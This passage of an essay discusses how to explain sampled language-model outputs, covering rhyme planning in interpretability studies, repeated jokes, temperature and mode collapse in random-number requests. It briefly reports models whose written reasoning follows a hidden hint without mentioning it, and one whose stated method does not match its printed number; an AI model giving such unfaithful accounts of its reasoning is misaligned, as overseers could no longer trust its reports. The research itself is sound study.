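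Sometimes no single sentence decides the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong option. They picked 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied the first part of each one's reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong option, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look at a problem, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A comparison that holds the response fixed would miss this influence, because it leaves out how the prompt affects the answer through the words the model has already written.

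### Planning the end of a line

The best-known evidence that a model can settle on words in advance comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end.

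They traced the computation using features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of that line, a word that sets up a comparison with an animal.

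To test whether these features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues changed them in the original model. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit", and its earlier words changed to fit the new ending. When they injected a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", although it doesn't rhyme. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with an injected word in 70% of cases. Injecting "green" at other tokens of the couplet had no effect.

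"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tools may have missed the plan. The paper also reports that its tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are cases where the method worked.

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same thing in open models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the activations at the end of the first line made most models rhyme with a different sound about as reliably as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when the researchers steered it towards "-ight"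 it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word and let the model fill in the ending. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had made that rhyme more likely.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less planning in couplets. They require a plan to cause the later word and to shape the words leading up to it. The largest model they traced, Qwen-3 14B, met both conditions in a simple case. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it had an active feature for "accountant", which led it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, though, the Qwen models usually retrieved the rhyming sound only near the end of the second line. Changing the rhyme in advance also changed the earlier words, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. This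 conflicts with the results of Maar and colleagues, whose tests included Qwen models. The conflict may be partly due to differences in the tests, since Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they checked whether the new words helped.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the larger models of three families. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme substantially, in 63% of cases at the best layer. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line, which they could attend to at any time. This is another case where information is present but the model doesn't seem to use it.

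Work on reasoning models raises the same problem. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model has written any reasoning, simple classifiers can predict with over 90% accuracy whether it will use an external tool. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes similar results for final answers, and shows that pushing the activations in the direction the classifier found can reverse an answer. The paper cautions that the push may have acted directly on the final words and not on an earlier commitment.

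Such classifiers can distinguish between prompts but not between runs on the same prompt, because those runs all start from the same activations. If the model uses the tool on half of its runs on a given prompt, the classifier will be right half the time. High accuracy therefore suggests that many prompts largely settle the outcome, but the classifier can't explain why two runs on the same prompt ended differently.

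The same is true of the couplet. Suppose the model samples its second line, which sometimes ends in "rabbit" and sometimes in "habit", and both words are active at the line break on every run. The plan explains why the line ended in "rabbit" rather than "green", much as the contents of the urn explained why the ball was not purple. But it explains only the odds of "rabbit" rather than "habit". An early draw in the line, such as "like" or "a", may then decide between them. In most of the open models, the evidence is for a planned sound rather than a planned word, so even more depends on the draws.

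The couplets show that a model can prepare an ending and still leave several endings open, so the contrast Bigelow and colleagues draw between people and language models is too sharp. They suggest that people usually know roughly what they will say before they speak, whereas a model's answer is settled as it generates the words. For example, someone who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" will correct it, but a model might continue with a story about a hole.

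### A drawn token as a cause

Once a token is in the text, it affects later computation in the same way as a word of the prompt, however it was produced. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the current British head of state and begins by stating the year. If it writes 2021, it will probably answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. Suppose the sampler could easily have drawn either year and drew 2021. The year is then a good explanation of why the model said Queen Elizabeth rather than King Charles. But there may be no explanation of why it wrote 2021 rather than 2024 beyond the probabilities of the two years, unless we count the random number the sampler used.

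The first answer satisfies most of the accounts that had trouble with a single draw. Lipton's Difference Condition needs a second history for comparison, and two runs that are identical until one produces 2021 and the other 2024 provide it. Sober's inequality also holds, because Queen Elizabeth is much more likely than King Charles once 2021 is in the text. Lewis can count the year as a cause of what follows. Woodward would ask whether the model would have named the Queen without that token. Resampling can show that it rarely would have, but that may not be enough to satisfy his account.

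The year can explain the conclusion even if nothing explains the year. Similarly, we accept that syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, even if nothing explains why Smith rather than Jones caught syphilis.

A more serious problem is that the forking token may be part of the answer. In the joke example, "because it wrote 'did' after 'Why'" merely points to the second word of the séance joke. Similarly, in a physics question, GPT-3.5 chose between 9 (54%) and 8 (29%) for the first digit of the result, and citing the 9 hardly explains why it answered 9.8. The year is a better explanation because it is separate from the monarch's name and we can see how the year leads to the name.

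The parenthesis in the electricity problem is also separate from the answer, and it did cause the error, but it is a poor explanation because we can't see why it should matter. To explain the error better, researchers would have to look for a pattern across runs. Macar and colleagues found such patterns when a small Qwen model decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. Sentences with similar meanings had similar effects in different runs. A remark that the applicant's last job was more senior, for example, usually made a rejection more likely. If such a remark appears by chance in one run and a rejection follows, we can cite the remark as an explanation and support it with evidence from many other runs.

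When many small choices all favor the same answer, as they did with the professor's hint, no single draw explains much of the result. The best explanation is the hint that biased them all, just as the contents of the urn explain the overall result of 1,000 draws better than any one draw does.

Finding a forking token requires the text and access to the same model, but not the seed or the sampler's code. If the model hides its reasoning, the full text is hard to obtain, and resampling the visible answer may show only that the outcome was settled before that answer began.

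## Jokes: what counts as the same answer

Resampling works by counting how often the model gives each answer. This is easy in mathematics, where two solutions are the same answer if they end in the same number. With jokes, someone has to decide when two texts are the same joke, and that decision can change which explanation is right.

### A thousand jokes from ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times in early 2023, using ten wordings of the request and starting a new conversation each time. A few replies contained several jokes, so this gave 1,008 samples. Removing exact duplicates left 348 different texts, and removing openings such as "How about this one" and small differences in formatting left 128. After they also grouped different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes covered 917 of the 1,008 samples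 (elsewhere the paper gives 909).

The most common joke, about a scarecrow that won an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times. The third most common was "Why was the math book sad? Because it had too many problems." The table shows how many samples fit each of four descriptions of the math book joke, from narrowest to broadest.

| Description | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
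| The math book joke in its usual wording | 92 | 9% |
| The math book joke in any wording | 121 | 12% |
| One of the 25 common jokes | 917 | 91% |
| A joke in question-and-answer form | 1,007 | 99.9% |

Suppose ChatGPT told this joke in its usual wording. "Why this string?" is a question about the exact text, so the foil can be another version of the same joke, such as "Why did the math book look so mad?", which came up nine times. The double meaning of "problems" can't explain the choice because both versions have it. The foil would often differ only in its opening or line breaks, since such differences accounted for 220 of the 348 texts.

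"Why this joke?" needs a different joke as the foil. The math book joke came up more often (121 times) than the one about a cookie that went to the doctor because it felt crumbly (79 times), so it seems to meet Sober's condition that the fact be more likely than the foil. It came up less often than the scarecrow joke (140 times), so it seems to fail the condition there, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

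The random draws can have had very little to do with why the model told a pun, since almost all the jokes relied on wordplay. The explanation must lie in the request, the network or its training. A pun was likely enough to meet even Hempel's old threshold of 0.5 for an explanation, although no single joke reached 0.15. Chance therefore largely determined which joke the model told, even though a pun of some kind was close to inevitable.

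Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT picked its jokes from a fixed list, and took the uneven counts as evidence against this. We think the counts rule out only a list from which every joke is equally likely to be picked. A network that had memorised 25 jokes, some much more firmly than others, would behave as if it were picking from a list with unequal chances. All 25 puns were already on the internet, so ChatGPT may have recalled them without constructing any.

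### Two texts, one joke

Some jokes are easy to group. ChatGPT asked both why the bicycle fell over and why it didn't stand up by itself, and the answer to both was that it was two-tired. It is less clear whether a joke about a sad physics book is the same as one about a sad math book, or whether a duck crossing the playground to get to the other slide is the same as the chicken that ChatGPT used more often. Jentzsch and Kersting treated the duck as a modification outside the 25 jokes, but someone else could reasonably count it as the chicken joke.

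Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained Mistral-12B on a standard collection of instructions and model answers, and printed ten of its replies to "Tell me a funny joke" in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The replies include all three jokes from our invented example. The séance joke appears four times, the atoms joke three times, and the toothless bear and two other jokes once each.

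The three copies of the atoms joke were identical. The four copies of the séance joke varied: two ended in an exclamation mark, one ended in a full stop, and one had "Q:" and "A:" in front of its two halves. If we count identical strings, the atoms joke was the most common reply, with three copies to the séance joke's two. If we ignore these differences and count jokes, the séance joke was the most common, with four. If we count set-ups, half of the replies were about a chicken, because one other joke put the chicken on a playground.

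Ten samples are too few to establish which joke was more probable. But the order can change in the same way when we know the probabilities exactly, because the probability of a joke is a sum over all the texts that tell it:

$$P(\text{joke}) = \sum_{\text{texts that tell it}} P(\text{text})$$

A joke with many wordings can therefore be the most likely joke even if none of its wordings is the most likely text.

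Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models and concluded that text has "no agreed-upon units of variation". One researcher described getting stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that made them similar. We doubt that any one way of grouping answers is right for every purpose, but the question being asked usually suggests one. Someone who asks why they got the séance joke would count it as the same joke with or without its exclamation mark. A programmer whose software fails whenever a reply begins with "Q:" would group replies mainly by whether they begin that way.

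### How temperature can reverse the order

Temperature can change which of two whole answers is more probable, although it can't change which of two tokens is. Suppose a model begins a joke with opening X (probability 0.6) or opening Y (0.4). After X it tells one of two jokes, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and after Y it always tells the same joke. At a temperature of 1, the two jokes that begin with X have overall probabilities of 0.33 and 0.27, and the joke that begins with Y has 0.40.

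| Setting | X, first joke | X, second joke | Y's joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Y's joke is the most likely at a temperature of 1, but greedy decoding never produces it. Greedy decoding picks X, the more likely opening, and then the more likely of X's two jokes. That joke becomes more likely than Y's when the temperature falls below about 0.72.

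This happens because the sampler applies the temperature separately at every token. Ansari (2026) makes this point in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* about numbers that take several tokens to write: we can't find their probability at a new temperature by rescaling the probability of the whole number. If the temperature acted on whole answers, their order would never change. But lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of opening X from 0.60 to 0.69, and then raises the first joke's share after X from 0.55 to 0.60. The probability of that joke therefore rises at both steps, while the probability of Y's joke falls at the opening and can't rise afterwards, because it is the only joke that follows Y.

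If the model tells Y's joke at a temperature of 1, then under Sober's condition we can use the mechanism to explain why it told that joke rather than X's first joke. At a temperature of 0.5 we cannot, even though the network is the same.

The reversal also depends on how we group the answers. If X's two jokes are two wordings of the bicycle joke, we should add their probabilities. The bicycle joke then has a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1 and is more likely than Y's joke at every temperature.

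### A million poems

Poems show the same repetition on a much larger scale. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 openly available models write 1,130,888 poems, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. The poems are very repetitive as a set, though each may look original to the person who asked for it. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

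Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they use so little of what they can do. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, but the most common 1% of its pairs made up 31 to 50% of all the pairs in its poems, counting repeats. In a collection of published human poems, the figure was 12%. The comparison is rough because the human collection contained only 1,442 poems and had a different mix of forms and topics.

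The inventories are large, but we are less sure that they show an unused ability. In a million poems, even things a model almost never writes will turn up. Some of the rare words were errors, such as "dimened" for "dimmed", and some of the variety must come from the prompts, which asked for poems on subjects from romance to incarceration. Researchers would have to ask a model for its rare rhymes to find out whether it can use them well.

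Rare outputs also have to be explained differently from common ones. We can explain the word "light" in a poem by citing a strong preference that appears in thousands of other poems by the same model. There is no such pattern to cite for a rhyme that the model used once in 70,000 poems, so the explanation has to rely much more on the particular random draws from the model.

### Random numbers that are nearly fixed

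Requests for a random number mostly avoid the grouping problem, because we can easily tell whether two replies contain the same number. The number can look like the result of chance even when the network gave it nearly all the probability before sampling. Jokes can mislead in the opposite way, since random sampling may have picked a joke that looks deliberately chosen.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, at a temperature of 1. The model answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. For integers from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases. Newer models can also favor one number. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 always gave the same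 integer between −10 and 10, whether the request was in English or Chinese. Kimi-k2.5 spread its answers almost evenly in English but always gave one number in Chinese.

A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily explain its answer. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers in seven languages and could read the reasoning of one, a version of DeepSeek-R1. This model considered using dice, coin flips, the digits of π and its own birthday. In one case it supposed that the time was 3:14:23, divided 23 by 5 and took the remainder, 3. That was also the most common answer from every model tested on that range in Spanish. Often the model settled on one number in its reasoning and then printed another, so the stated method can't have been the full explanation.

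Counting replies can't show whether the network or the sampler is responsible, so Ansari calculated the probabilities directly. For each integer, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model would stop there. Without the stopping probability, the total for "1" would include every reply of "17". He then added the probabilities of the same number with and without a leading space.

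Ansari scored each model by the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. A uniform distribution scores 0, and the maximum with 30 numbers is 0.967. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which had learned only to continue text, scored 0.135, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.966. When Ansari started the instruction-trained version's reply with "Answer: ", the probability that it would continue with 17 was 1.000 to three decimal places. Instruction training made the distribution less uniform in all 15 pairs of models he compared. Top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, added a median of only 0.035 to the score at a common setting, so most of the concentration was already in the network's own probabilities.

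These two versions of Gemma need different explanations for the same output. If the base version outputs 17, little in the network favours 17 over 16, so the random draw may be the only explanation for why it gave 17 rather than 16. It would be roughly true to say that 17 was chosen at random. That would be false if the trained version outputs 17 after "Answer: ", because the network makes 17 the result of almost any random draw.

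Raising the temperature can't easily undo this. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 0.7 and B with 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the distribution correctly when asked. For some requests of this kind, its top two logits differed by more than 14. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a difference of only 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85, or 16.5, but OpenAI's limit is 2.

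### Why training narrows the choice

Researchers call this concentration of probability on a few outputs mode collapse. The best evidence that later training contributes to it comes from models whose developers have published every training stage. Jang and colleagues measured how far the distribution of OLMo-2's answers was from the one they had asked for at each stage. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained heavily on code stayed close to its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-trained version reached 0.54.

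Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. A model trained on a small set of example answers may learn the common patterns and ignore the rare ones, and it may also forget some of the variety it had learned before. They designed a training objective to counter both. On short creative prompts, it reduced the overlap between Mistral's replies from 44.5 to 21.2 on a scale of 100. The base model scored 12.7. Training with this objective also made the jokes more varied, though not always better. One was "Why do fire fighters fight? Because they have nine lives."

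The training data matter too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares three lines of Olmo 3 models and reports that how much the same training method reduced variety depended on the data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models were more varied than smaller ones as base models, but less varied after further training. The proposed reason is that larger models fit the example answers more closely.

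None of this explains why a particular joke or number becomes the favourite. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models give 42 often because it is common in their training data. Coronado-Blázquez objects that 1 is more common and should then be the favourite, and thinks models learn which numbers people give when they try to be random. Ansari's results cast doubt on this explanation too. Base models learn from huge amounts of human text, yet several gave close to uniform answers, and the trained models' favourite matched the human one only between 1 and 10, where both were 7.

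Models also repeat themselves in creative writing. According to Reif and colleagues, they often name invented characters "Elara Voss", although the name did not appear in public records or published text before 2023. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a recurring story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias back to training documents, and describes this as the first such study of a specific case of mode collapse. A similar study of the atoms joke could help explain why models tell it so often.

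### What an account of the network could explain

We know of no published study that has traced a model's choice between two jokes through its network. *Jokes Aside* (2026), which deals with double meanings, says that large models can produce humour but that their inner workings don't help explain it. The closest work we have found changes how varied a model's answers are. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) enlarged weights that were important on prompts such as "Surprise me" but not on prompts such as "Be precise". This reduced repetition on three tests of creative thinking, but it doesn't explain why a model gave one creative answer rather than another.

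The methods needed to study jokes already exist. Researchers could sample many replies, group them by joke, and find the forking tokens where the main candidates separate. If those tokens were "did" and "don't" after "Why", patching between requests with and without "spooky" could identify the components through which "spooky" makes the séance joke more likely. But "did" may lead to several jokes, including the playground one, so a component that favours "did" may favour chicken jokes in general.

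How the model constructs the pun is a separate question. "To get to the other side" works because it is the old answer about the chicken and the road, and because a séance is supposed to reach the dead. Researchers could check whether features for both meanings are active before the punchline, as others have found features for a planned rhyme before the model writes the line that ends in it. They could also replace "séance" with "supermarket". If the model still wrote "to get to the other side" with the same confidence, it would probably be repeating the old joke, with the second meaning playing little part in its choice of words. If its confidence fell sharply, "séance" would be contributing to the answer, though perhaps only because the model had memorised the whole joke from the internet.

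A successful study of this kind could explain why a handful of jokes have most of the probability, what makes each of them likely, and how the model completes a pun once it has begun. How much would still depend on the random draw varies with the request and the model. For Gemma's 17, almost nothing would. Mistral told the séance and atoms jokes about equally often, so the study could explain why it was likely to tell one of the two, but which one it told would still depend on the draw.
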